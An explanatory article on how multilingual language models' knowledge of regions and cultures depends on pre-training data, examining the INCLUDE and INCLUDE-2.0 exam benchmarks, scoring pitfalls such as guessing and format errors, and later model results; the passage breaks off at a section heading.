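# What multilingual language models know about regions and cultures, and how it depends on pre-training data

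## How language models learn about places and cultures

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies offer these models to people who write in a hundred or more languages, but the models answer questions about a region's law, history and customs less well in some languages than in others. INCLUDE, a benchmark from 2024, measures these differences with local exam questions in 44 languages. A common explanation is that the models' training text contained too little about the places in question. Judging this explanation requires knowing how a model learns facts and what else can cause wrong answers.

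### From text to facts

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. The list for Meta's Llama 3.3 models has about 128,000 entries. Common English words usually have their own entries, while the tokenizer tends to split a word in Khmer or Tigrinya into several tokens.

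Training then happens in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, developers give the model a stretch of text, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. They then adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After training on enough sentences like "The capital of Kyrgyzstan is Bishkek", the model gives "Bishkek" a high probability whenever a text leads up to it, which is roughly what "knowing" the capital means here. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts. The result is a "base model".

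A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training, which comes after pre-training, teaches it to follow instructions and answer in the desired form. It can also add facts, but developers rely on pre-training for broad knowledge. A model may fail a test question about a fact it learned in pre-training if post-training barely covered the language and the model answers in the wrong form.

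Without a search engine, a language model can know a fact only if its training text stated or implied it. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a small model (572 million weights) trained only on English and computer code, and continued its pre-training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They also trained versions on copies of the Persian text from which they had removed material about the subjects of 500 test facts. For each fact, the model had to pick the right answer from five options, and the four wrong ones were deliberately close to it.

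With the Persian text intact, the model got 46.6% of the facts right in Persian. When the team deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of a test fact, which was 8.5% of the text, accuracy fell to 32.4%. As a control, they deleted almost as much text at random but kept every sentence about the test facts. Accuracy was then 47.2%, so the drop came from losing the facts rather than from having less text.

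In a milder deletion, Oji and colleagues removed only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, which made up 0.6% of the text, and accuracy fell only to 40.0%. They suspect that the model still learned the link from documents that imply it by mentioning the two in separate sentences.

### How the web's text divides among languages

Most pre-training text comes from the web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models command 30 languages, lists each language's share of the pages in a 2026 crawl. English has 41.06%. Arabic has 0.65%, with about 370 million speakers. Icelandic has 0.038%, with 370,000 speakers, and Tagalog has 0.010%, with about 80 million. Per speaker, Icelandic has around 800 times as many pages as Tagalog.

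W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives different figures, with English at 49.5% in mid-August 2026, Spanish at 6.0% and Bengali at 0.1%. Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026) explain in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* that such figures differ because W3Techs counts websites and Common Crawl counts the pages it has collected, and that neither counts tokens. The software that identifies languages in Common Crawl also probably misses some pages in non-Latin scripts. English may well have a smaller share than in either count. OBDILCI, a group that measures languages online, allows for sites that publish in several languages in *MECILDI V1 First Run on Tranco Series* (2026). It finds that only 22% of pages on the million most visited sites are in English. But even a correction of that size would barely narrow the gap between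 English and Tagalog, which is about 4,000 to one in Common Crawl.

A low-resource language here is one with little digital text available for training. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text exists. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (August 2026) reports that in low- and middle-income countries, even languages with hundreds of millions of speakers can be scarce online. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's low-resource status to the Philippine internet being largely in English.

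Languages labelled "low-resource" can also lack different kinds of data. Persian often has this label, yet Mortazavi and colleagues point to a Persian corpus of 72.9 billion tokens. They argue that Persian lacks human-labelled examples for particular tasks and specialist fields. A model's knowledge of a region depends more on the amount and subject matter of ordinary running text. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that in its large public web corpus, 70% of the language collections draw more than half their documents from Bible and Wikipedia sites. Such a collection could contain nothing about local traffic rules.

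### Three ways to fail one question

A school exam in Kyrgyzstan might ask, in Kyrgyz, how many strings a komuz has, and offer two, three, four and six as answers. The komuz, a plucked lute and the country's best-known folk instrument, has three. A model that answers "six" may be wrong for any of three reasons.

The model may be unable to read the question (a *reading failure*). With too little Kyrgyz in its training text, it may not work out that the question is about strings. It would then also have trouble with a Kyrgyz question about the angles of a triangle, but might be able to answer the komuz question in English. For this reason, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), the successor to INCLUDE, uses region-agnostic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, as a control. The komuz question is region-specific.

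How well models read a language varies and follows the supply of text in that language fairly closely. Burkert and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back. Translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share, although the penalty for low-resource languages is shrinking with newer models. Fluent output can make a model's grasp of a language look better than it is. When asked whether sentences were grammatical, most models did little better than chance, though linguists had picked those sentences because models got them wrong.

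Or the model may interpret the question correctly but be unable to answer it because no text it trained on, in any language, gave the answer. This is a *missing fact*, and translating the question will not help. Romanou and colleagues expect such gaps mostly in what they call region-embedded knowledge, such as traditional instruments, home cooking, folk practices and local historical figures, which English reference works seldom cover. The komuz does have English encyclopedia entries, so a large model's training data probably covers it, but may not cover a variant known only to players in one valley.

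The remaining possibility is a *recall failure*, in which the model gets the Kyrgyz question wrong even though it reads Kyrgyz competently, the fact was in its English training data, and it answers correctly in English. A Kyrgyz speaker who learned about the komuz from an English book could tell a friend about it in Kyrgyz, but models do this unreliably. Researchers call this ability to use knowledge across languages cross-lingual transfer.

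Oji and colleagues tested how well facts a model knows in English carry over to Persian. The model trained without any Persian sentences about the test subjects answered 39.9% of questions correctly in Persian when it knew the fact in English. It still scored 24.4% in Persian on facts it got wrong in English, so knowing the English fact added only about 15 points. The model that kept its Persian text scored 59.7% on the facts it knew in English.

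The model did worst on local facts. People and things from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284 mentions in the English training text, against 196,000 for subjects of worldwide fame, and the model got only 21.1% of the facts about them right even in English. Most of the errors look like facts the model never learned, not facts it failed to recall. The experiment covers one small model design and two languages with different scripts, so a frontier model may well transfer more between languages. Greater size may not be enough, though, since Oji and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which larger models recalled more facts overall but weren't much better at transferring them.

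*PolyFact* (2026) summarises studies of models' inner workings that trace recall failures to the start or the end of the process. The model may fail to turn the question into an internal form that its languages share, or it may reach the right concept but fail to put it into the right words. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) provides some direct evidence that models hold facts they fail to recall. In its experiments, asking questions by way of other languages brought out local facts that direct questions had missed, without further training or outside information.

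Romanou and colleagues write that a model may also answer wrongly because it falls back on English-language or Western assumptions. For example, a model that treated the komuz as a kind of guitar would be expected to answer "six." A model can fall back on such assumptions when it lacks a fact, but they could also override a fact it has, for instance when a question asks for a speed limit and the limits of larger countries appear far more often in the training text.

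Asking the same question in English only partly separates these causes. A wrong answer in both languages suggests that the model lacks the fact. If it answers correctly in English but not in Kyrgyz, a reading failure and a recall failure are equally plausible, and telling them apart requires Kyrgyz questions without local content. The remedy depends on the cause. A model that reads Kyrgyz poorly needs more Kyrgyz text on any subject, while one that lacks the fact needs text about Kyrgyz life in any language it reads well. In a recall failure the model has already learned the fact, but Kyrgyz text that states it would probably still help.

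### What a multiple-choice score measures

Most studies of regional knowledge use multiple-choice questions because a program can mark them in any language. Random guessing scores 25% on average with four options, 20% with five, and 50% on yes-or-no questions. Researchers call this score "chance".

Guessing inflates raw scores on multiple-choice questions. If a model can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses evenly among *n* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*. With four options, a score of 40% therefore corresponds to *k* = 20%, and a score of 55% to *k* = 40%. A fall from 55% to 40% would mean that the model can answer half as many questions without guessing.

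Models rarely guess evenly among the options. Oji and colleagues tested an English-only model on the Persian questions before it had seen any Persian. It scored 26.0%, where chance was 20%, and 31.4% when they replaced the close wrong answers with random ones of the same type. A model can often link a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing anything about the person, which is enough to pick the right answer if the other options are Berlin and Lima. A score therefore depends partly on how carefully the wrong answers were chosen.

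The scoring method can also lower a model's score. Some researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option. Others have the model write its answer, look for the letter, and usually count a response with no recognisable option as wrong. These format errors can push a score below chance. Romanou and colleagues have the models write the letter, partly because probabilities are not available for several commercial models. They concede that this may measure the ability to follow instructions as well as knowledge of a region.

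### Why translated benchmarks miss regional knowledge

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to compare models. The quickest way to make one in Yoruba is to translate one from English. Researchers have usually chosen MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. The translated questions keep the subject matter of the English originals.

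*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2024) measured how many MMLU questions depend on local knowledge. At least three people judged whether each of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, required knowledge of a culture, a region or an English dialect. By majority vote, 28% did. The share was highest in the humanities, at 68%, and below 4% in science and mathematics. Of the questions that required knowledge of a region, 84.9% concerned North America or Europe. Western culture received 86.5% of the culture labels and African cultures 1.1%. In one subject, on moral judgement, the questions include an instruction to apply the moral standards of the United States.

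A Yoruba translation of MMLU tests whether a model can answer questions about subjects such as physics and American law in Yoruba. Most of its questions have the same answer everywhere, so it can expose failures to understand written Yoruba. But it measures almost nothing about a model's knowledge of Nigeria. A model could score very well without knowing any of the road signs in Lagos.

Reviewers changed 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked, so translation errors may explain some of the models' wrong answers. The choice of questions also affects how models rank. Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on the whole sample, then separately on its culturally sensitive and neutral questions. The order changed more on the sensitive questions (an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language) than on the neutral ones (3.4). Some of this difference may be noise, since there were fewer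 sensitive questions (792) than neutral ones (2,058).

### What "culture" means in this research

Singh and colleagues define cultural knowledge as recognising a group's beliefs, values, customs and artistic expressions. Benchmarks mostly cover less than that. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and finds that researchers rarely model culture directly, instead using stand-ins such as country, language, food, or answers to a values survey. It also discusses the criticism that a "trivia-centered" approach reduces culture to fixed facts, such as the one tested by the komuz question.

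*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) contrasts encyclopedic knowledge and high culture with questions about food preferences and how to greet people. Manners are harder to test with four-option questions, partly because several answers may be acceptable. There is little reason to assume that a good exam score carries over to manners, since Bagheri Nezhad reviews a finding that a model's multilingual ability does not reliably predict how well its answers match local values.

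## Exam questions in 44 languages: the INCLUDE benchmark

To test what a model knows about Greek law or Armenian history, researchers need questions written by people in Greece and Armenia. Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *INCLUDE*, found many in existing exams: school and university tests, professional certificates, and driving and boating licences. Their paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, popularized the idea that models struggle with culture-specific questions in languages missing from their pre-training data. It gives evidence that models struggle with such questions and with such languages, but it doesn't test the combination.

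### Collecting the exams

The full collection has 197,243 multiple-choice questions from 1,926 exams in 52 countries, in 44 languages and 15 scripts. The team sent a questionnaire to researchers and student organisations at their university, and unpaid volunteers pointed them to exams. Programs extracted the questions from the exams, many of which were PDFs or web forms. Native speakers, all of them co-authors, then compared the extracted text with the original documents. They corrected mistakes, dropped questions that referred to a picture or a table, and made sure that reading-comprehension questions came with their passages.

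The native speakers checked 118,606 questions in this way, 60.2% of the total. The other 78,637 came from other researchers' published benchmarks, including ArabicMMLU, its Chinese, Persian and Turkish counterparts, and EXAMS, a set of high-school questions in 16 languages.

Because the questions aren't translated, they have neither MMLU's American subject matter nor its translation errors. However, each language has different questions, which makes scores harder to compare. The Yoruba and French translations of MMLU contain the same questions, so a lower score in Yoruba is at least partly due to the language. In the INCLUDE subset that most of the analyses use, the Hebrew questions come mostly from a driving test and the Belarusian questions mostly from language exams, so a lower score in Belarusian may only mean that language exams are harder.

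### Four labels for whole exams

Romanou and colleagues gave each exam one of four labels so they could compare questions that depend on a place with questions that do not.

| Label | Share of questions | What the questions require | Typical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 34.4% | Knowledge that is the same everywhere | Mathematics, physics, chemistry |
| Region-explicit | 18.8% | Local laws, rules or procedures | Law, accounting, driving licences, professional certificates |
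| Cultural | 16.4% | A particular place's history, literature, language or norms | Armenian history, Greek literature |
| Region-implicit | 30.4% | Possibly some local context | World history, management, sociology |

They labelled exams rather than questions because labelling each question would have cost too much. Every question in an accounting exam therefore counts as region-explicit, even one that only requires a division. The region-implicit label covers subjects that the team suspected of varying between places but could not say how. Nearly a third of the questions have this label, and the paper does not estimate how many of them need local knowledge. Only the region-explicit and cultural exams, which contain 35.2% of the questions, are clearly about a place.

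### The BASE and LITE subsets

Running GPT-4o on the whole collection cost more than $1,000, so the team drew two smaller sets for general use. INCLUDE-BASE has 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language, of which up to 500 come from subjects with regional content and 50 from science and mathematics. INCLUDE-LITE has 10,770 questions, with at most 250 per language, all from region-specific subjects. Every question in both sets has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The team left out questions with fewer options and removed extra options from questions with more.

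The sampling reduced the share of region-agnostic questions from 34.4% in the full collection to 7.8% in BASE, or about 1,770 questions for all 44 languages combined. Some languages have none. The Georgian part consists of history, language and law, the Basque part of professional certificates, and the Nepali part of driving licences and professional certificates.

### Scores in 2024

GPT-4o answered 77.3% of BASE correctly in the standard set-up, where the model sees five solved examples before each question and the instructions are in the question's language. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, scored 70.6%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B 61.4% and Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B 52.4%. Among models with about eight billion weights or fewer, scores ran from 37.2% for Aya Expanse 8B to 54.5% for Google's Gemma 7B. Correcting for guessing lowers GPT-4o's score to about 70% and Aya Expanse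 8B's to about 16%. All of these models are now long out of date.

Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family, by about 12 points for Aya Expanse and 7 for Qwen2.5. Romanou and colleagues point out that the pre-training data within each family was the same. A small model's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that its pre-training data lacked the fact, since a larger model might have learned it from the same data.

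The team also tried adding a line to the instructions that named the question's region and asked the model to consider its culture. GPT-4o did no better with it (76.2%, against 77.3% without). A popular explanation for such errors is that the model answers for the wrong country. *Beyond translation*, an article by EPFL, the Swiss technical university that led the project, opens with a chatbot that answers a Greek question about traffic rules in fluent Greek but according to British law. A model that often made this mistake should improve when the instructions name the country. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the question's language had usually already indicated the country. If so, GPT-4o was seldom confused about which country a question concerned, and most of its errors had another source. It is also possible that a one-line reminder was too weak to change its answers.

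### Declared and undeclared languages

Many developers do not disclose which languages their pre-training data contains. Cohere and Alibaba do so for Aya Expanse and Qwen2.5, and the paper counts 23 and 22 languages respectively. Romanou and colleagues could therefore compare languages that each developer had declared with languages it had not. They used Aya Expanse 8B, Aya Expanse 32B and Qwen2.5 7B, and sorted the 44 languages for each model into three groups:

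- languages that the developer had declared;
- undeclared languages in a script that some declared language uses;
- undeclared languages in a script that no declared language uses.

Among languages a developer has not declared, Azerbaijani counts as having a familiar script because it uses Latin letters, while Georgian counts as having an unfamiliar one because it has its own alphabet.

All three models did best in their declared languages. In undeclared languages with a familiar script, Aya Expanse 32B scored 44.1% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 51.7%. In languages with an unfamiliar script, the models did badly, often worse than chance, with the one exception of Aya Expanse 32B in Georgian.

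One would expect this ordering if missing training text were the cause, but the drop from one group to the next is not always large. Qwen2.5 7B's 51.7% is only 2.4 points below its average over all 44 languages, while Aya Expanse 32B is 8.3 points below its own average.

Cross-lingual transfer may have raised scores in the undeclared languages with a familiar script. Romanou and colleagues give the example of Turkish text helping with Azerbaijani. Scores may also have risen because some text in the undeclared languages entered the training data by accident (language contamination). The team thinks contamination matters less for languages with a unique script, because language identification software makes fewer mistakes with them.

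They do not explain the Georgian exception. The Georgian exams may be easy, since GPT-4o scored 87.6% on them, ten points above its average, but Aya Expanse 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did poorly on the same questions. Accidental Georgian text in the pre-training data would not explain the exception alone either, because the smaller Aya model was pre-trained on the same data.

The larger problem is that the comparison pools all the questions in BASE, and 92.2% of them are regional to some degree. With so few region-agnostic questions as a control, it is hard to tell whether a model failed to understand a question or didn't know the fact it asked for. BASE has no Georgian algebra questions, for example, so a low score in Georgian could have either cause.

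### Cultural questions and national history

Romanou and colleagues studied question types with GPT-4o only. Among the regional labels, GPT-4o did worst on cultural questions and next worst on region-explicit ones. Region-agnostic questions were also among the hardest, because many of them are mathematics or chemistry problems, which were difficult for models of that time. Differences in accuracy between the labels therefore partly reflect how hard the subjects are.

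A medical licensing exam is harder than a driving test in any country, and the region-explicit label does not separate this difficulty from that of knowing local rules. Driving and boating licence exams depend heavily on local rules, yet they were GPT-4o's best category, at 82.1%. Professional certification exams, which mostly have the same label, were its worst, at 70.1%. In Persian, it scored only 43.2% on certification exams but over 66% in geography and sociology. On Greek medical licensing questions it scored 54.1%, compared with about 71% for Greek overall.

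History allows a fairer comparison, since many countries examine both their own history and world history. Using 11,148 questions from the full collection, the team compared GPT-4o's scores on the two kinds of exam in each language that had both. It did better on world history in every language except Telugu. Some gaps in BASE are large. In Armenian, GPT-4o got 41.1% of the world-history questions right but only 26.3% of those on Armenian history, about what guessing would give. In Kazakh, it scored 94.9% on world history and 78.4% on national history. Each Armenian score is based on only 95 questions, so the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

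The national and world history questions share a language and a subject, so an inability to read Armenian would lower both scores. They differ in content, and presumably in how much text exists about it. This is good evidence that GPT-4o knew less about national history than about world history, but the reason is less clear. Schools usually teach their own country's history in more detail, so the national exams may cover lesser figures and more obscure dates. GPT-4o may also have learned some of the facts from English text and failed to recall them in Armenian. The size of the deficit also varies a lot. GPT-4o scored 78.4% on Kazakh history, slightly above its average for the whole of BASE.

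The team also read 150 GPT-4o answers by hand, in Chinese, Turkish, Bengali, Greek, Korean and Armenian. They attributed 38.6% of the errors to a lack of regional knowledge, 32% to hallucination (which they defined as not following the prompt), 26.7% to gaps in general factual knowledge and 2.7% to arithmetic. They had picked the subjects in which GPT-4o lagged furthest behind its other scores in the same language, so these shares probably do not hold for INCLUDE as a whole. A person reading a wrong answer also cannot tell whether the model never learned the fact or failed to recall it.

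### Two results that do not join up

The claim that models struggle with culture-specific questions in languages absent from pre-training combines the two analyses. Testing it would require scoring the same model on region-specific and region-agnostic questions in both declared and undeclared languages. If the model lacks local knowledge because its pre-training data had too little text in a language, the gap between declared and undeclared languages should be wider for region-specific questions. If it is merely worse at understanding undeclared languages, the gap should be about the same for region-specific subjects such as law and region-agnostic ones such as algebra.

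The INCLUDE paper does not report these four scores for any model. It compares declared and undeclared languages for three open models, but mixes all types of question. It compares question types for GPT-4o, whose training languages OpenAI has not disclosed. GPT-4o's trouble with Armenian history could come from a shortage of Armenian text, a shortage of text about Armenia in any language, or a harder exam.

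Romanou and colleagues connect the two results in their introduction, where they add in parentheses that leaving a language out of training limits how much regional knowledge a model acquires. EPFL goes further and attributes the poor results in Urdu and Punjabi to a lack of good training data. This interpretation may well be right, but nothing in the paper distinguishes it from the alternative that the models read these languages poorly.

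BASE is too small for the missing test. It has at most 50 science and mathematics questions per language, which gives each language's score a margin of error of about 14 points either way. A team with enough funding could try the test on the full collection, which has about 68,000 region-agnostic questions, although these also differ in difficulty from one language to another. In INCLUDE-2.0, Romanou and colleagues instead pair each question with an English translation.

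The paper contains one hint that the make-up of the training data matters. Qwen2.5 7B trails GPT-4o by 23 points on BASE as a whole but beat it on the Chinese questions, 78.3% to 68.1%. Alibaba, a Chinese company, presumably trained Qwen on a great deal of Chinese text. That text may have included some of the exam questions, because part of the Chinese material in INCLUDE comes from a benchmark that was already public. The team ran a program that estimates whether a model has seen a given text in training, and got rates on BASE of 0.13 for Qwen2.5 7B, 0.02 for Aya Expanse 8B and 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. The rates were only slightly lower for newly collected questions, so either questions from outside the published benchmarks also leaked or the program raises many false alarms.

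Training mainly on one language did not guarantee a good score in it either. On the Japanese questions, the Japanese model calm2-7b-chat scored 25.0%, which is chance level, while Qwen2.5 7B scored 64.7%. Baichuan-7B, which the team tested as a Chinese model, scored 38.7% in Chinese. The comparison is rough because these models are small and some are older than the multilingual ones, but it shows that having a language in the pre-training data is not enough to do well on that country's exams.

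### How hard the exams are

Romanou and colleagues concede that exam difficulty and the mix of subjects vary between languages. Their figures suggest that the effect is large. They sort languages into high, medium and low availability by how much text each has in mC4, a web corpus. GPT-4o's reported scores average higher in the medium group (80.5% across 18 languages) than in the high group (77.2% across 15), and are lowest in the low group (71.7% across 11).

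| Language | Availability of text | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Macedonian | Low | 92.4% |
| Georgian | Low | 87.6% |
| Tagalog | Low | 87.4% |
| German | High | 66.9% |
| Chinese | High | 66.1% |
| Persian | High | 64.6% |

GPT-4o scored higher in Macedonian than in German, probably because the Macedonian exams were easier rather than because it knew more about North Macedonia than about Germany. Its lowest score in any language was 50.9%, in Belarusian, where most of the questions came from language exams.

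Nine languages have both newly collected questions and questions from older benchmarks, which allows a more direct check. For each model, the team calculated R² across these languages, the share of the variation in its scores on the new questions that its scores on the old ones account for. R² for GPT-4o was 0.077, so its score on the older questions in a language was almost no guide to its score on the newer ones. Qwen2.5 14B had the highest R², 0.546. Comparing different models within one language gave generally higher values, from 0.495 in German to 0.985 in Chinese.

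INCLUDE seems fairly reliable for ranking models within a language, but much less reliable for ranking languages. Romanou and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is most useful for languages that had no test before. But a language's score also seems to depend heavily on which exams the volunteers happened to find. With only nine languages, the exact R² values mean little. The same problem affects the comparison of declared and undeclared languages, and could make the gap between them look too large or too small.

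### Wrong answers and unreadable ones

Romanou and colleagues count format errors as wrong answers and call the resulting score "total accuracy". "Answer accuracy" is the share of correct answers among the responses that contain an answer option. The scores below are for BASE with five solved examples in the prompt. The language of the instructions varies, but the questions are always in their original language.

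| Model | Instructions | Total accuracy | Answer accuracy | Format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | In-language | 77.3% | 79.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4o | English | 76.3% | 78.0% | 2.2% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | In-language | 52.4% | 56.2% | 16.9% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | English | 56.6% | 62.7% | 9.7% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | In-language | 37.2% | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | English | 46.0% | 50.7% | 9.2% |
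| Qwen2.5 7B | In-language | 54.1% | 55.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | English | 55.2% | 55.2% | 0.0% |

The in-language figures for the Aya models are not quite consistent. If 18.0% of Aya Expanse 8B's responses had no usable answer and 43.8% of the rest were right, its total accuracy should be 35.9%, but the reported figure is 37.2%. For Aya Expanse 32B, the same calculation gives 46.7%, well below the reported 52.4%. One possible reason is that the team averaged the results language by language and that format errors were concentrated in the languages where the models did worst. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

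A model that guesses evenly but makes format errors on 18% of questions will score 20.5%, below chance. Romanou and colleagues think this likely explains the below-chance results in languages with unfamiliar scripts, where they used in-language instructions. The Aya models made most format errors in that setting. A score of 15% in such a language would therefore show that the model often failed to answer in the expected form, not that it had less knowledge than a model that guesses at random.

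With English instructions, Aya Expanse 8B gained 8.8 points on the same questions. Romanou and colleagues conclude that the language of the instructions mainly affects the form of the answers, not the models' regional knowledge. That fits Llama 3.1 70B, whose answer accuracy stayed at about 68% when it reasoned step by step, whichever language the instructions were in. It fits the Aya models less well, since their answer accuracy rose by about 7 points with English instructions. The comparison is not exact, because a model that makes fewer format errors is marked on more questions.

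Scores also depend on the scoring program. Romanou and colleagues repeated the test with the Evaluation Harness, a standard tool that usually compares the probabilities of the answer options. They write that results from the two methods stayed within 1%, which is roughly true of most models, but Aya Expanse 8B scored 47.2% with in-language instructions, ten points more than before.

The length allowed for an answer can matter as much as its form. When the team limited GPT-4o to 50 tokens per response, it scored 51.4% in Uzbek. With 512 tokens it scored 68.6%, a gain of 17.2 points. Armenian gained 13.1 points and Malayalam 12.9, while Serbian, Hebrew, Ukrainian and several others gained nothing. The average gain was 3.1 points. The team read the responses and found that in the languages with the largest gains, GPT-4o often explained the question before answering and so ran out of tokens.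 A researcher who set a short limit to save money could have greatly underestimated what GPT-4o knew about Uzbekistan.

This may have affected the comparison of declared and undeclared languages. In an appendix, Romanou and colleagues report a limit of 40 tokens for the small models and 512 for Aya Expanse 32B and GPT-4o. If the tokenizer splits a script into many pieces, 40 tokens may be only a few words. The limit cannot be the whole problem, because Llama 3.1 8B made no format errors with 40 tokens, while Aya Expanse 32B made many with 512.

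The Armenian results are a reason for caution about how precise the scores are in general. GPT-4o gets 53.6% in Armenian in the paper's breakdown by subject and 41.1% in its test of answer length, although both tests used five solved examples and instructions in Armenian.

More recent work on grammar also suggests that a model can have a skill it does not use when asked a direct question. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages, one grammatical and one not, so chance was 50%. Averaged over the largest model from each of six families, post-trained models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 78.3% of the time, but chose it 69.6% of the time when asked which sentence was correct. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.2% to 57.3%.

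Post-training can also weaken a model in smaller languages. Chen and Jumelet found that it lowered the probability-based score from 65.3% to 62.5% in the languages with the least web text, and from 97.9% to 94.5% in the seven with the most. The first drop is about 18% of the model's margin over chance, and the second about 7%. In INCLUDE the clearest case is Gemma 7B, which scored 54.5% as a base model and 38.7% after post-training, with no format errors in either case. Romanou and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly on English data weakened what the model had learned in pre-training. If so, the 16-point drop was not caused by text missing from pre-training.

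### Later models

AI companies have since begun testing their own models on INCLUDE. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports an average INCLUDE score over five runs at maximum reasoning effort, but no scores for individual languages. For Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June and share the same weights, a commenter in Hacker News' *System Card* thread listed 90.5% on INCLUDE, 93.2% on Global MMLU and 92.9% on MILU, a benchmark in ten Indian languages and English.

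If the second-hand figure of 90.5% is right, the share of INCLUDE questions that the best models can answer without guessing has risen from about 70% for GPT-4o to about 87%. The test conditions differed, because GPT-4o got its 77.3% without extended reasoning. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 leaves out INCLUDE but keeps Global MMLU and MILU.

An average over 44 languages can hide large differences, and Anthropic published scores by language only for the other two benchmarks. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February, which also covers models from Google and OpenAI. These are the results for Global MMLU:

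| Model | English | High-resource average | Mid-resource average | Low-resource average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 83.8% | 76.7% (Igbo) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 92.2% | 91.6% | 85.5% | 80.8% (Igbo) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.4% | 86.2% (Yoruba) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 87.2% | 82.4% (Yoruba) |

Global MMLU's questions are translations, so these gaps arise mostly because models have difficulty reading the questions or recalling the facts, with some translation errors contributing. By early 2026 the gaps were small in most languages but still large in a few. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.4 points lower on average than in English, and 16.2 points lower in Igbo.

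On MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.7% in English, slightly higher in Hindi (92.8%), and on average 2.3 points lower in the Indian languages than in English. The average gap between English and the Indian languages was 2.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.7 points for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Test settings still affect these models' scores. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global MMLU when it could reason at length, a larger difference than the average gap between its scores in English and in other languages. Anthropic also excluded the few responses that its software could not read, which Romanou and colleagues would have marked wrong.

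Sonnet 4.6 did worst in Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali. INCLUDE doesn't cover these or any other language native to sub-Saharan Africa, so a high INCLUDE average leaves out the languages where frontier models were weakest. EPFL announced that the next version would add African languages.

According to Chen and Jumelet, Alibaba reports 119 languages and dialects for Qwen 3 and 201 for Qwen 3.5, up from the 22 that Romanou and colleagues counted for Qwen2.5. Few of INCLUDE's 44 languages can still be undeclared for a model like Qwen 3.5, so repeating the 2024 comparison of declared and undeclared languages with it would probably require exams in other languages.

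## The same questions in two languages: INCLUDE-2.0

In INCLUDE-2.0 (November 2026), Romanou and colleagues tried to distinguish whether a model fails a question because it reads the language poorly or because it doesn't know the fact, which the first INCLUDE could not do. They asked the models every question both in its original language and in English translation. They also labelled each question by how its answer depends on a place, so that the region-agnostic questions could serve as a control.

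### Four kinds of question

INCLUDE-2.0 has over 220,000 four-option exam questions in 91 languages and 22 scripts, from 86 countries. About 78% of them are new, and the rest come from public benchmarks. Native speakers collected and checked the new exams in return for either $0.50 to $0.70 a question or co-authorship. The benchmark covers 32 African languages, and 13 of its languages come from Nigeria. The team also recorded the country of each exam, since many countries can share a language. The Spanish questions, for example, come from 20 countries.

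The labels describe four types of question. The Ghanaian examples below are illustrations, not questions from the benchmark.

| Type | What settles the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | The answer is the same everywhere | What do the angles of a triangle add up to? |
| Region-conditional | Local rules or institutions settle it, so another country could have a different answer | What is the speed limit in towns? |
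| Region-anchored | A fixed fact about a place that English reference works usually cover | In which year did Ghana become independent? |
| Region-embedded | A fixed fact about a place, found mostly in local-language or specialist sources | Which drum leads a particular dance of the Ga people? |

In the first INCLUDE, Romanou and colleagues labelled whole exams. For INCLUDE-2.0, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labelled each question separately, checking the categories in a fixed order. It labelled a question region-conditional if the answer depends on the jurisdiction. Otherwise it chose region-agnostic for universal knowledge, then region-anchored for well-documented facts about a place. The remaining questions were labelled region-embedded.

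Because of this order, a question about an obscure Ghanaian by-law counts as region-conditional, however few sources mention the by-law. The order also makes region-embedded the category for questions that fit none of the other types. A question about the plural of a Twi noun would probably be labelled region-embedded, because it concerns neither a jurisdiction nor universal science and isn't obviously a fact about Ghana. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, with 28,000 questions, but the paper does not break the four types down by subject.

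### Scores by type

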